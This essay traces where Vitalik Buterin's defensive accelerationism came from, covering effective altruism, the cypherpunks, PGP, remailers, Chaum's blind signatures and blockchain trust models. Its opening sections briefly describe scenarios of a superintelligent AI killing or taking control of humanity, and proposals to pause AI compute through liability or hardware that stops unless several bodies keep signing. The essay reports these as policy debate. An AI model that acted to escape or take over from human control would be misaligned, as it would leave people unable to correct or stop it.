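# Where defensive accelerationism came from: cypherpunks, Ethereum and differential technological development

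## What d/acc claims and which sources it names

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a program for steering technological progress. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set it out in the essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) and restated it in a second essay, *d/acc* (January 2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, without handing more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" means that some technologies should advance faster than others.

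Buterin wrote the first essay during a dispute over how fast technology should advance. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. Its followers want technology in general to advance faster. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in a similar spirit in October 2023. A month later, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to fire its chief executive, which set off a public argument over whether the company was moving too fast.

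Buterin took something from each side. He begins with life expectancy, which rose so much over the twentieth century that even the world wars appear only as dips, and concludes that delaying technology by a decade would do great harm. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that pursuing profit will not by itself lead in the right direction. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

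He has three fears about AI. A superintelligent system might kill everyone. It might let people live but take control of everything, leaving them little more than its pets. Or surveillance and automation might let a tiny elite rule a country forever. He reasons that if OpenAI can serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, 500 politicians might control a population with similar tools. He objects that most plans for preventing extinction give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and so make this tyranny more likely. Defensive technology appeals to him because it might reduce both risks. People have less need of a powerful protector where attack is hard, and his favorite example is Switzerland, which is protected by its mountains. To keep people from becoming pets, he also proposes tools that tie AI ever more closely to human minds, such as brain-computer interfaces.

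Much of the 2023 essay lists technologies to build. For physical defense, Buterin wants infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. For defense against disease, he wants filtered air, germ-killing ultraviolet light and vaccines that any country can make from open instructions. He divides digital defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where agreement is easy, such as a hacker emptying someone's account, while what he calls info defense covers disputes such as two camps accusing each other of lying. One example of info defense is Community Notes, the Twitter feature that favors corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum. He concedes that this sorting is rough and that a critic could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" in some examples, because they help well-meaning people reach agreement but don't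 defend anyone against a threat.

In 2025 Buterin explained the program by describing what would happen if any of its three parts were missing. Without the preference for defense, it becomes a decentralized e/acc, in which no one has a monopoly but attack stays easy, until there is a catastrophe or someone takes power in the name of protection and keeps it. Without decentralization, everyone's safety depends on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, whoever breaks the agreement to hold back gets ahead. He also addressed the criticism he had found most compelling, that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, long before the defenses were ready. He proposed two stopgaps: legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a means of cutting the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In February 2026 he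 again opposed indiscriminate acceleration toward human-level AI and offered d/acc as the alternative, 林田 reported in *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表* for the crypto news site Coinspeaker.

### Cryptography, blockchains and two communities

For most of history, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key safely, by courier or registered mail. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed a way to avoid this, which became public-key cryptography. In its usual form, each user has two mathematically linked keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the secret key will open it. The owner can also sign a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. This is secure only if nobody can compute the secret key from the public one in a reasonable time,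 which mathematicians believe but have not proved.

A blockchain, which relies on those signatures, is a record that many computers hold in identical copies. Users sign the entries they want to add, and the computers follow common rules to agree on which entries come next, so no bank or company has to maintain the record. Buterin calls this a "shared hard drive". Bitcoin, the first blockchain, tracks a currency. Ethereum, which went live in 2015, also stores and runs programs, so its users can set up markets, funds and votes whose rules no single operator can change. Ethereum had a market value of about $450 billion when Buterin discussed his essay with 80,000 Hours in 2024.

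80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, belongs to the other community relevant here, which is made up of effective altruists and rationalists. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or working lives. Rationalists, who gathered in the late 2000s around blogs such as LessWrong, want to reason better and catch their own errors. Many people belong to both groups, and much of the early worry that AI might wipe out humanity developed among them.

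### The ancestors Buterin names

The central idea of Buterin's 2023 essay is that some technologies favor defense and should be promoted, while others favor offense and should be discouraged. He writes that this idea has roots in effective altruist literature, where "differential technology development" means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. He refers readers to an exposition that Oxford researchers published in 2022. Near the end, he tells effective altruists that d/acc is "a re-branding" of their idea, with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

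That remark comes from a list in which Buterin explains to one school after another why d/acc should suit them. He tells e/accs that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc, and libertarians that it is a subspecies of techno-libertarianism. He gives the same assurance to solarpunks, who imagine a green and communal high-tech future, and also addresses public health advocates and followers of the economist Glen Weyl. Most of this is weak evidence of where d/acc came from, because Buterin was recruiting. He could tell solarpunks that d/acc would suit them without claiming to have learned anything from solarpunk. The entry for effective altruists is different because he had already credited them with the idea itself in the body of the essay.

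Buterin also acknowledges smaller debts. David Friedman, a libertarian economist, predicted in *Future Imperfect* that physical life would come under increasing surveillance while cryptography kept online life private. Buterin says that this was one of his big hopes, but that events have made it look far from guaranteed, which is why he emphasizes cryptography. He takes the example of Zomia from James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Zomia is the uplands of Southeast Asia, where the terrain helped people stay out of reach of states. He mentions it again, alongside Switzerland, in the opening of the 2025 essay.

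By 2025 Buterin's emphasis had shifted, and he called d/acc "an extension of the underlying values of crypto" to other areas of technology. He listed those values as decentralization, censorship resistance and an open global economy and society. He also looked beyond crypto, taking the word "empowerment" from the Pirate Parties, which campaigned in Europe in the late 2000s for looser copyright and online privacy. He mentioned Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, for his focus on "access to tools", John Stuart Mill for setting education beside liberty, and the designer Buckminster Fuller for wanting the whole world to take part in solving its problems. But he wrote only that d/acc "echoes" a liberal tradition that includes Brand and Mill, and he added Fuller with a "perhaps". He seems to be naming thinkers with similar views more than explaining where he got the idea.

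Buterin does not name Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who formulated differential technological development, in either essay, so Bostrom's idea reached them through the wider literature. Buterin does quote Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world" once, in 2025. In the quoted passage, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio around the clock. Buterin presents this as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid.

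The two essays also do not name the cypherpunks, the programmers who set out in the 1990s to secure privacy by writing cryptographic software. Buterin credits "crypto" and its values but does not say where those values came from. If d/acc descends from the cypherpunks, it does so through Bitcoin and Ethereum, and the evidence has to come from other sources.

### Three grades of evidence

People who like strong encryption, distrust governments and think about the far future tend to sound alike whether or not they have ever met, so a lineage based only on resemblance may be wrong. It helps to distinguish resemblance from named influences and documented contact.

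A named influence is one that Buterin credits in the essays, such as differential technology development or the values of crypto. Such credit is the strongest evidence of influence available, though authors choose which influences to credit partly with their readers in mind.

A documented contact is a record that particular people met, corresponded, read each other's drafts or shared a stage. Buterin's 2023 essay provides such a record at the top, where he thanks his reviewers, including Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a rationalist organization that works on AI risk; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who has paid for much research on human extinction; Karl Floersch, an Ethereum developer; and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. Buterin evidently showed his draft to people from several camps, but the essay's acknowledgment doesn't include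 what any of them changed.

Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) featured Buterin and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado at Ethereum's developer conference. It closed *d/acc Discovery Day*, a program that Buterin helped to organize and that ranged from pandemic prevention to brain research. The panel is good evidence of whom d/acc had brought together by November 2024, but it came too late to have influenced Buterin's essay of a year earlier. His first interview with 80,000 Hours, in 2019, at least came early enough to have influenced it.

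The d/acc research group, whose members examine the philosophy critically, place the 2023 essay in an atmosphere of accelerationism, effective altruism, transhumanism and xenofeminism. Buterin's own statement supports the link to effective altruism. Neither essay offers evidence of a link to xenofeminism, a feminist theory that welcomes technology as a way past supposedly natural limits, so at most one can claim a resemblance. The physicist Michael Nielsen also groups d/acc by resemblance. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) describes d/acc, effective altruism, e/acc and the progress studies movement as versions of "technocratic capitalism". He may well be right about what they share, but that wouldn't show who had learned from whom.

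### Is d/acc a new name for Ethereum's politics?

Not everyone accepts Buterin's account of where d/acc came from. In the week the first essay came out, a writer for the crypto news outlet Unchained suggested that d/acc could be seen as "a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism" that defines the Ethereum community's politics. The writer treats effective altruists mainly as opponents, and thinks Buterin likes their ideas less than any others he discusses. The writer also connects Buterin's dislike of control by a small board with his efforts, over nearly a decade, to reduce his own power over Ethereum.

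This view has considerable support, and Buterin came close to conceding it in 2025 when he remarked on extending crypto's values. He also draws on his experience with Ethereum when discussing AI. He doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope, partly because the Ethereum community had to work hard to stop one program from dominating the network. That program's share fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, which he attributes to deliberate, coordinated effort because the market had not reduced it unprompted.

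But this reading leaves out too much. The Unchained writer omits the passage that credits effective altruists with the core idea. Buterin gives extinction its own section and cites a survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance at 5 to 10 percent on average, yet the Unchained writer reports that he gives "short shrift" to fears of destructive AI. Buterin's own estimate of a terrible outcome such as extinction was around 10 percent in 2023, and he told 80,000 Hours the following year that it had fallen to 8 or 9 percent. Left-libertarianism also doesn't explain why anyone should rank technologies by whether they help the attacker or the defender. Two days after the essay appeared, Nielsen wrote that he thought it showed what it would mean to take differential technology development seriously.

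Both descriptions of d/acc as a "rebranding" are probably half right. Its rule for choosing technologies comes from the effective altruists, as Buterin himself says. Its refusal to let a central body apply that rule owes much more to Ethereum.

It is also unclear how settled Ethereum's politics are. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s political identity is on trial (again)* responds to critics who complain that the culture leans left. It argues that the protocol's design is about as far from communism as one can get, and is better compared to Friedrich Hayek's "spontaneous orders". This mixture of politics may predate Ethereum. In an article on Ethereum's culture, Brody, Kneese and Frizzo-Barker (2023) describe an older "Californian Ideology" that joined libertarian hopes for technology to a communal streak. They draw on a history by Fred Turner centered on Stewart Brand, one of the people Buterin named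 in 2025.

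## The cypherpunks: privacy secured by cryptography instead of permission

In 1992 Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, and Eric Hughes, a programmer, began gathering cryptographers, engineers and hackers to discuss how encryption could defeat state surveillance. Jude Milhon named the group "cypherpunks", a pun on "cipher" and the cyberpunk novels of the time. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) reports that nearly a thousand people used the group's mailing list in the 1990s. Many of them thought laws and company policies were a poor way to protect privacy, because whoever grants a protection can withdraw it. John Gilmore, an early member, told a conference in 1991 that he wanted privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws".

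### Why cypherpunks write code

The cypherpunks took many of their ideas from the cryptographer David Chaum. *Security Without Identification* (Chaum, 1985) warned that computers were laying the foundation for "a dossier society". Shops, banks and government offices identify a person by the same name, birth date or number, so anyone who joins their records can infer where that person goes and whom they know. Chaum also took seriously the organizations' need to protect themselves from bad checks and stolen cards, but their obvious remedy, identity cards and more closely linked records, would make the dossiers more detailed.

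He proposed that each person use a different "digital pseudonym" with every organization. Your bank might know you as 451 and your landlord as 314. Your own pocket computer would turn a certificate issued to 451 into one for 314, so the landlord could confirm that you pay your debts without learning your pseudonym at the bank. Organizations would rely on codes that had not been proved secure, though nobody knew how to break them. Individuals would have a stronger guarantee, because even if every organization conspired and tapped every line, they would not have enough information to link the pseudonyms, however much computing power they used.

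Chaum thought the choice was urgent because whichever design came first would gain momentum and become hard to reverse. He expected the choice to affect democracy and how centralized the economy became. Buterin similarly thinks that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that Chaum influenced him.

In March 1993, Hughes set out the group's creed in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. He defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". When two people deal with each other, he reasoned, each remembers what happened and can talk about it. A law could forbid them to talk, but Hughes valued free speech even more than privacy, so he wanted each side to learn as little as possible. A clerk who sells you a magazine for cash, for example, doesn't need to know your name. Hughes concluded that an open society needs anonymous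 ways to communicate and pay. He thought people would have to build these themselves, since governments and companies gain from sharing what they know about us and won't stop out of kindness.

This led to the maxim "Cypherpunks write code". The group would publish its programs for anyone in the world to copy, and Hughes believed that nobody could then destroy them or shut down a widely dispersed system. He wrote, "We don't much care if you don't approve of the software we write." In his welcome message to new subscribers, which May reprinted in *Cyphernomicon*, his 1994 guide to the movement, Hughes added that "cryptographic protocols make social structures". In other words, the rules by which computers exchange messages help determine who has power over whom.

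Phil Zimmermann reached similar conclusions through peace activism. He recalls in *The Early Roots of PGP* that he was working nearly full-time for the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign in the 1980s when he saw the need for a program to protect human rights overseas and grassroots political groups. He created PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which uses public-key cryptography to encrypt email. Zimmermann (2001) recounts in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he released it in June 1991 and that a friend posted it on Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists.

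Zimmermann points out in *Why I Wrote PGP* that two centuries ago, anyone could have a private conversation by going behind the barn. Telephones and email ended that, and computers made spying cheap. He compares steaming open letters to fishing with a hook and line, and scanning email for keywords to driftnet fishing. He asks people with nothing to hide why they don't send all their mail on postcards. Envelopes arouse no suspicion because nearly everyone uses them, so he wanted everyone to encrypt their email too, as "a form of solidarity". He also worried that surveillance equipment would outlast the good intentions of whoever installed it, since laws can change overnight while a telephone network lasts for generations.

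### Sending mail through a chain of strangers

Encryption conceals the contents of an email but not who is writing to whom. The simplest fix is a remailer, a server that strips the sender's address from a message and forwards it. The largest of the early ones, anon.penet.fi, had more than 500,000 users, according to Carleton University's *Anonymous remailers, Types 0-3* (2023). Its operator, Johan Helsingius, kept a file that matched pseudonyms to real addresses. This made him a trusted third party, someone users had to rely on to behave well. A court could also demand the file. He closed the service in 1996 after legal trouble set off by the Church of Scientology.

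Hughes had written a remailer in 1992 that didn't need such a file. According to a participant's account in *The Earliest CP Remailer DID Emphasize Anonymity* (1996), he learned enough of the programming language Perl on a Saturday to write it on the Sunday. From the start, users could send a message through several remailers in a row. Suppose Alice wants to reach Bob through three of them:

1. She encrypts her message with Bob's public key and attaches Bob's address.
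2. She encrypts the result for the third remailer, then encrypts that for the second and finally for the first, each time attaching the address of the next stop. She now has envelopes within envelopes.
3. The first remailer opens the outer envelope with its secret key. It finds the second remailer's address and another sealed envelope, which it forwards without Alice's name.
4. The second remailer does the same. The third finds Bob's address and a message that only Bob can read.

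The first remailer has Alice's address but not Bob's, and the third has Bob's but not Alice's, so police who seize one remailer's records will not find the whole route.

The idea goes back to Chaum's 1981 paper, *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, which showed that a single honest machine in the chain could keep an outsider from matching senders to recipients. Chaum's machines also handled messages of uniform size and released them in sorted batches, which the early cypherpunk remailers did not. The Carleton notes compare the flaw to shipping a rabbit, a goat and an elephant in wooden boxes, where an observer can identify each animal by the size of its box. According to Free Haven's *remailer history*, an attacker would have to compromise every remailer to break the security of the whole network. That is true for an attacker who targets the operators,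 but one who watches the traffic may not need to compromise any remailers.

A later system, Mixmaster, cut messages into equal-sized pieces, held them in pools and forwarded a random selection at intervals. This delayed messages, and it protected people only if enough others were sending mail at the same time. Hughes had acknowledged this kind of dependence in his manifesto: "Privacy only extends so far as the cooperation of one's fellows in society."

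### Cash that the bank cannot trace

A bank could issue digital money by signing a number and promising a dollar to whoever returns it. But if the bank sees the number when it signs, it will recognize the number when a shop deposits it and know where its customer spent the money. Chaum's answer was the blind signature, which he compared to an envelope lined with carbon paper. You seal a blank slip inside, and the bank takes a dollar from your account and stamps the outside. The carbon paper copies the stamp onto the slip, which you remove and spend. When the shop deposits the slip, the bank recognizes its own stamp but cannot tell which of the many envelopes it stamped that day held the slip.

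In the version for computers, Chaum replaces the slip and the envelope with numbers. The bank has a public number *b* and a secret number *d*. Raising any number to the power *b* and then to the power *d* gives the original number back. This is possible because the computers use arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division.

1. Your computer picks a note number *n* and a random number *r*, which acts as the envelope. It sends the bank *n* × *r*ᵇ.
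2. The bank deducts a dollar from your account and raises what it received to the power *d*. The *r*ᵇ turns back into *r*, so the result is *n*ᵈ × *r*.
3. Your computer divides by *r*, leaving *n*ᵈ, which is the bank's signature on a note it has never seen.
4. The shop raises *n*ᵈ to the power *b*, which gives *n*, and checks that half of its digits repeat the other half. Without this pattern a forger could make up a signature and work out which note it fitted.
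5. The bank repeats the check, makes sure that *n* isn't on its list of spent notes, and pays the shop.

This example uses small numbers and leaves out the repeated digits. Every result is the remainder after division by 33, *b* is 3 and *d* is 7. If the note is 2 and the envelope is 5, your computer sends 2 × 5³ = 250, which leaves 19. The bank raises 19 to the seventh power, which leaves 13. Your computer then removes the 5 and gets 29, since 29 × 5 = 145 also leaves 13. The shop cubes 29 and gets 2, the original note. The bank saw 19 and 13 when you withdrew the money, and sees 29 and 2 when the shop deposits it. In the full system, exactly one *r* would connect any given withdrawal to any given deposit, so the bank has no reason to prefer one match over another.

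Chaum wanted some payments to remain open to investigation. A payer can reveal a note's number and let the bank trace who deposited it, which makes the system unattractive for bribery and extortion. But a bank still has to keep the list of spent notes, so users have to trust it with their money even though it can't follow their spending.

### The fight over Clipper and export controls

The political conflict began before the mailing list existed. A 1991 Senate crime bill included a clause that called for makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read encrypted messages when the law authorized it. The clause was non-binding, but it alarmed Zimmermann enough that he gave PGP away. Protests by civil libertarians and industry groups soon defeated the clause.

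In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for products such as secure telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, designed its secret algorithm. Each chip would have its own key, and the government would keep a copy "in escrow" to use when the law allowed. The scheme was voluntary, but Zimmermann thought the next logical step was to outlaw all other encryption. In 1994 FBI director Louis Freeh said that he would have to seek legislation if encryption outside government control blocked wiretaps. The computer industry opposed the chip, and it was never widely adopted.

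The government also classed encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Zimmermann asked a friend to mark an early internet posting of PGP "US only". In 1995 MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a book. Zimmermann (1995) justified this on grounds of civil liberties in *Author's preface to the book*. In late 1999 the administration dropped most of the export rules.

Zimmermann credits this victory to the spread of PGP, years of public outcry and pressure from industry. He was a participant, and it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered. Software companies had their own reasons to want strong encryption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which Gilmore co-founded, fought for it through court cases and public advocacy. So I don't think the 1990s prove that publishing code is enough without politics, but it did change what a government could achieve.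 Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried that many people would learn from PGP's source code how to write strong encryption of their own.

The export decision left much unresolved. A 1994 law still required telephone companies to build wiretapping access into their switches, and Zimmermann thought Americans still needed to firmly establish their right to use encryption at home. Ramiro and de Queiroz note that proposals for government access have often returned since. The right to encrypt also didn't solve Chaum's original problem. A shop that asks for your name and records your purchases can build a dossier on you even if you encrypt every message you send it.

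### Civil libertarians and anarchists

Some cypherpunks wanted privacy for its own sake, while others saw it as a way to weaken the state. May, from the anarchist wing, wrote in *Cyphernomicon* that reducing governments' power to coerce and tax was "what really powers the list". But he conceded that most members were probably not anarchists, and he counted "staid Republicans" and assorted leftists among them. Perry Metzger, also an anarchist, said it was unfair to describe the others as anarchists.

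People who used the same mathematics could disagree sharply about taxation. May wrote that many members advocated strong encryption as a way to evade taxes. Chaum suggested a system that would let organizations refuse to deal with citizens who had not filed their tax forms, without learning their identities. The two wings also disagreed about compromise. After the EFF helped shape a wiretapping bill, May regretted having joined it, whereas Zimmermann called privacy "as apple-pie as the Constitution". Buterin's fear of a permanent surveillance state could have come from either wing, but he shares the civil libertarians' hope for an open and democratic society.

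According to Hack Curio's *cypherpunks write code*, members of both wings had a narrow view of surveillance because they were mostly white, male and Western, and overlooked how differently the police treat different groups. Zimmermann recalls that PGP's users included human rights workers in the Balkans and the political resistance in Burma, which partly answers this criticism. The tool was useful to people unlike its makers, though others might have chosen to build different tools.

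### Did the dream fail?

In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?* (2013), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined why so few people had adopted cryptography to protect their privacy. Low adoption is a serious objection on the cypherpunks' own terms, because Zimmermann's envelopes and the remailers work better when many people use them. As Ramiro and de Queiroz explain, Narayanan separates cryptography for security, such as protecting online payments, from cryptography for privacy. He divides cryptography for privacy into "pragmatic crypto", which tries to preserve the privacy people had before computers, and "cypherpunk crypto", which aims to change who holds power.

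One possible reply comes from Zimmermann, who observed three decades after PGP that strong cryptography was everywhere, in browsers, banking apps, disk encryption and the anonymity network Tor. But much of his list belongs to Narayanan's security category. A bank that encrypts your connection protects you from thieves but can still see what you buy. Messaging apps have improved privacy by bringing encryption to many people who never sought it out. But these people often have it because a company switched it on, and Hughes had warned against relying on companies for privacy. Hughes also predicted that encryption would spread worldwide and bring anonymous transaction systems with it. Encryption did spread, but most people still pay and communicate under their own names.

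In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that cryptography rearranges power, and he criticized his profession for drifting away from politics and treating its work as though it had little to do with social values. He thought better of the cypherpunks, who had kept cryptography and politics together. A researcher's politics can influence which problems get solved, even though the resulting technique can serve political ends regardless of what its inventor intended, as public-key cryptography serves both banks and dissidents. A bank has little reason to want a signature that prevents it from tracing its customers, and Chaum invented one because he was worried about dossiers. I think Rogaway is right about this, and his argument also supports Buterin's view that profit alone won't produce the protective technologies people need.

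### From PGP to Ethereum

Ramiro and de Queiroz count Bitcoin as a cypherpunk technology, but their definition covers almost anything that uses strong encryption to change the balance of power. Buterin's own writing is better evidence of cypherpunk roots. He claimed them in *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again*, published in December 2023, a month after the first d/acc essay, though neither d/acc essay mentions them.

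He argued there that cryptocurrency had put keys in users' hands, which PGP had failed to do. This is plausible because PGP is of little use until your friends install it too, whereas anyone who holds coins directly needs a secret key to spend them. But many owners leave their coins with an exchange, which holds the keys for them. Having a key also doesn't guarantee privacy, because Ethereum's public ledger allows the linking of records that Chaum had set out to prevent. Anyone can follow ordinary payments from one account to the next, and a person who connects an account to your name can look up its whole history.

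David Friedman forecast that the online world would be private. Buterin doubts this, and public ledgers and traffic analysis are two reasons to agree with him. The surveillance that Friedman expected in the physical world also threatens privacy online, since a camera above a keyboard can record a message before anyone encrypts it.

In March 2026 Buterin called for "sanctuary technologies". The phrase suggests a refuge, like the mountains of Switzerland and Zomia he invokes in the d/acc essays. Hughes had hoped to create such a refuge with software that anyone could copy and nobody could shut down. d/acc keeps this preference for protection that people can adopt without permission, and extends it beyond software. A family can install an air filter without waiting for a health ministry, and a country with open instructions for a vaccine can make its own without a foreign company's consent.

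## Blockchain design: removing trusted parties and staying neutral

Chaum's digital cash hid users' spending from the bank, but users still had to trust the bank with their money. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had taken part in the cypherpunk mailing list, thought designers accepted this kind of trust too easily. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) argued that a designer who writes a "trusted third party" into a system is handing an unsolved security problem to another organization. That organization may not exist yet, and somebody will have to staff, audit and pay for it.

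Szabo had helped to build one. Early advocates of public-key cryptography assumed that someone would vouch for who owned which key, and companies called certificate authorities took on the job. They turned out to be by far the most expensive part of the system. Verisign, the most popular, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost users a few dollars. Certificate authorities also decide who can run a secure website, because every such site needs a certificate. Szabo preferred the approach of SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers. Its designers accepted a small risk that an attacker could pose as the other computer during the first connection, rather than rely on an authority to prevent it. He knew of no case in which anyone had exploited this weakness to spy on an SSH user.

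Szabo didn't want to abolish every intermediary. Companies like Visa let strangers trade, and a good reputation saves customers a lot of research. But these firms are too specialized to adapt easily to a new kind of system, and new ones are expensive to build. He recommended replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a test he took from Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. He admitted that every system has vulnerabilities by that test, so the practical goal is to swap a large, costly institution for a smaller one plus some mathematics.

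*Proof of Stake*, Buterin's collected writings, includes an example from Ethereum's original white paper in which a saver relies on her bank for far less than usual. Alice puts her savings into a program on the blockchain. She and her bank, Bob, can each withdraw up to 1 percent a day, but she can switch off his access. Together they can withdraw any amount. If a thief steals Alice's key, she and Bob can move the money somewhere safe before the thief takes much of it. If she loses the key, Bob can slowly withdraw the money for her, and if Bob turns dishonest, she can cut him off.

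### How many people have to behave?

In *Trust Models*, a 2020 essay in the same collection, Buterin defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people". He asks how many people must behave as expected, out of how many, what motives they need to do so, and how badly the system fails if they don't.

The first two questions can be expressed in numbers. Suppose a system has eleven participants, each with a 10 percent chance of failing through dishonesty or a broken computer. Suppose too that the failures are independent, so one participant's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely.

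| Model | The system works if | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | the only participant behaves | 10% |
| N of N | all eleven behave | 69% |
| N/2 of N | at least six behave | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400 |
| Few of N | at least three behave | 1 in 22 million |
| One of N | at least one behaves | 1 in 100 billion |

The last figure is 0.1 to the 11th power, because all eleven must fail together. For N of N, the chance that everyone behaves is 0.9 to the 11th power, or 31 percent, and otherwise the system fails. Buterin calls this the "dystopian" model, since each additional person is another who can make the system fail. He later proposed using that fragility deliberately to pause AI hardware, which would stop running unless several bodies all kept signing.

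A blockchain is an N/2-of-N system because it works as long as honest people control most of the computing power or money behind it. One of N is the weakest of the five assumptions because it requires only one honest person. For example, some services process transactions away from the main blockchain and then report the results to it. If anyone can submit proof to the blockchain that a result is false, one honest checker anywhere in the world is enough. Buterin thinks needing any one of many people is closer to needing nobody than to needing one particular person, because you can switch to someone else if the person you're dealing with disappears. Needing nobody, or "zero of N", means checking the record yourself.

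Much of this was familiar to computer scientists. Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019) lists three standard assumptions about how many machines an attacker controls: all but one, fewer than half, or fewer than a third. Buterin adds more by asking about motives and damage than by counting how many participants must be honest. Szabo had already encountered the question of damage in Chaum's chain of mixing machines, the ancestor of the cypherpunk remailers. The chain needs only one honest machine to keep a message private (one of N), but every machine must work to deliver it (N of N). Szabo thought this tradeoff was sensible because a sender can resend a lost message but can't take back a leaked one.

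Buterin similarly separates "liveness" failures, in which you temporarily can't access your money, from "safety" failures, in which someone steals it. *Trust Models* doesn't mention Szabo, so the essay alone shows only that their ideas are similar. Both treat trust as something to measure and reduce. Szabo took some of his best examples directly from Chaum.

The figures in the table depend heavily on participants acting independently. If there is also a 1 percent chance that all eleven secretly agree to cheat, the one-of-N system fails about 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 100 billion, and the majority system fails about as often. Adding more participants won't help if they join the conspiracy too.

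### Three meanings of decentralization

Buterin had taken up this problem in 2017 in *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian think tank, later reprinted. He points out that four jet engines are safer than one, unless the same rogue employee sabotaged all four at the factory. Engineers call this common mode failure. A blockchain can fail this way if, for example, every computer runs the same faulty program or one government seizes most of the mining farms. On collusion, he asks whether Bitcoin's miners can be called independent when people controlling 90 percent of the mining power attend the same conference.

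He also thought people were using "decentralized" for three different things:

- **Architectural** decentralization concerns machines. How many computers make up the system, and how many can break before it stops?
- **Political** decentralization concerns control. How many people or organizations ultimately run those computers?
- **Logical** decentralization concerns whether the system behaves as one object. If you cut it in half, users and all, would both halves carry on?

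A traditional corporation is centralized in all three ways. The English language is decentralized in all three, since nobody runs it and two groups of speakers don't need to agree on anything. Blockchains run on many computers and have no single owner, but they are logically centralized because everyone has to agree on one record of who owns what.

These distinctions make it clearer when the table above applies. Eleven servers that belong to one company are architecturally decentralized and will survive a power cut, but they count as one of one against dishonesty, because the same company controls them all. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, from a16z, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, accepts only the political meaning of decentralization as useful, on the grounds that engineers already have words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural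 one. That is reasonable advice about vocabulary, but independent owners can all run the same faulty program, so a designer has to look at the machines as well as at who controls them.

The 2017 essay also contains an early version of an argument that became central to d/acc. Buterin observes that attackers often have the advantage in the modern world, and that splitting up a target can reduce that advantage. In his illustration, a $10 million building might cost $100,000 to destroy and a $1 million building $30,000, so an attacker would have to spend $300,000 to destroy ten of the smaller buildings. Buterin was thus connecting decentralization with defense six years before *My techno-optimism*, but he was writing about how to arrange a single system, not yet about which technologies the world should develop first.

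A drawback of decentralization in this sense is that a community unable to coordinate an attack may also be unable to coordinate a repair. Ethereum's developers and users once won praise for agreeing on and releasing an emergency fix within six days. Buterin wants to keep that ability while making it hard for miners to collude against everyone else. He suggests encouraging loyalty to the whole community over loyalty to one's own group, but he concedes that this is a social problem and that trade-offs are unavoidable.

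### Rules that don't pick winners

Even if no single operator can break the rules, someone has to write them, and that person could favor friends. Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, calls a mechanism credibly neutral if you can see from its design alone that it doesn't discriminate for or against particular people. He uses "mechanism" to mean a set of rules and incentives, such as an auction, an election or a market, that turns many people's choices into one decision.

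For example, "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is credibly neutral (ETH is Ethereum's currency). Giving Bob 1,000 coins because everybody knows he has written a lot of code isn't, even if Bob deserves them. A government that grants a 20-year monopoly to any inventor is acting more neutrally than one that appoints a committee to hand out $1 billion for cancer research. Buterin proposes four rules:

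1. **Don't write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism.** The result should come mostly from what participants do. A market doesn't need a rule against useless widgets, because people stop buying them.
2. **Publish the rules and let anyone check that the system follows them.** The inputs can stay secret, as votes do.
3. **Keep it simple.** With fifty adjustable settings, an insider can probably find a combination that helps a chosen group. With one or two, this is much harder.
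4. **Don't change it too often.** People who write a rule today can't easily predict whom it will help in ten years, and every revision gives them a new chance to help their current friends.

Buterin insists on the word "credible" because large groups cooperate only when members expect one another to stay. If I know a voting system is fair but suspect that you think it's rigged, I'll expect you to leave, and then I have less reason to stay. Everyone must therefore be able to see that the system is fair, and that everyone else can see this too. Buterin wants this to hold even for observers with little education who are hearing hostile propaganda, so a fair system that only specialists can understand wouldn't be enough.

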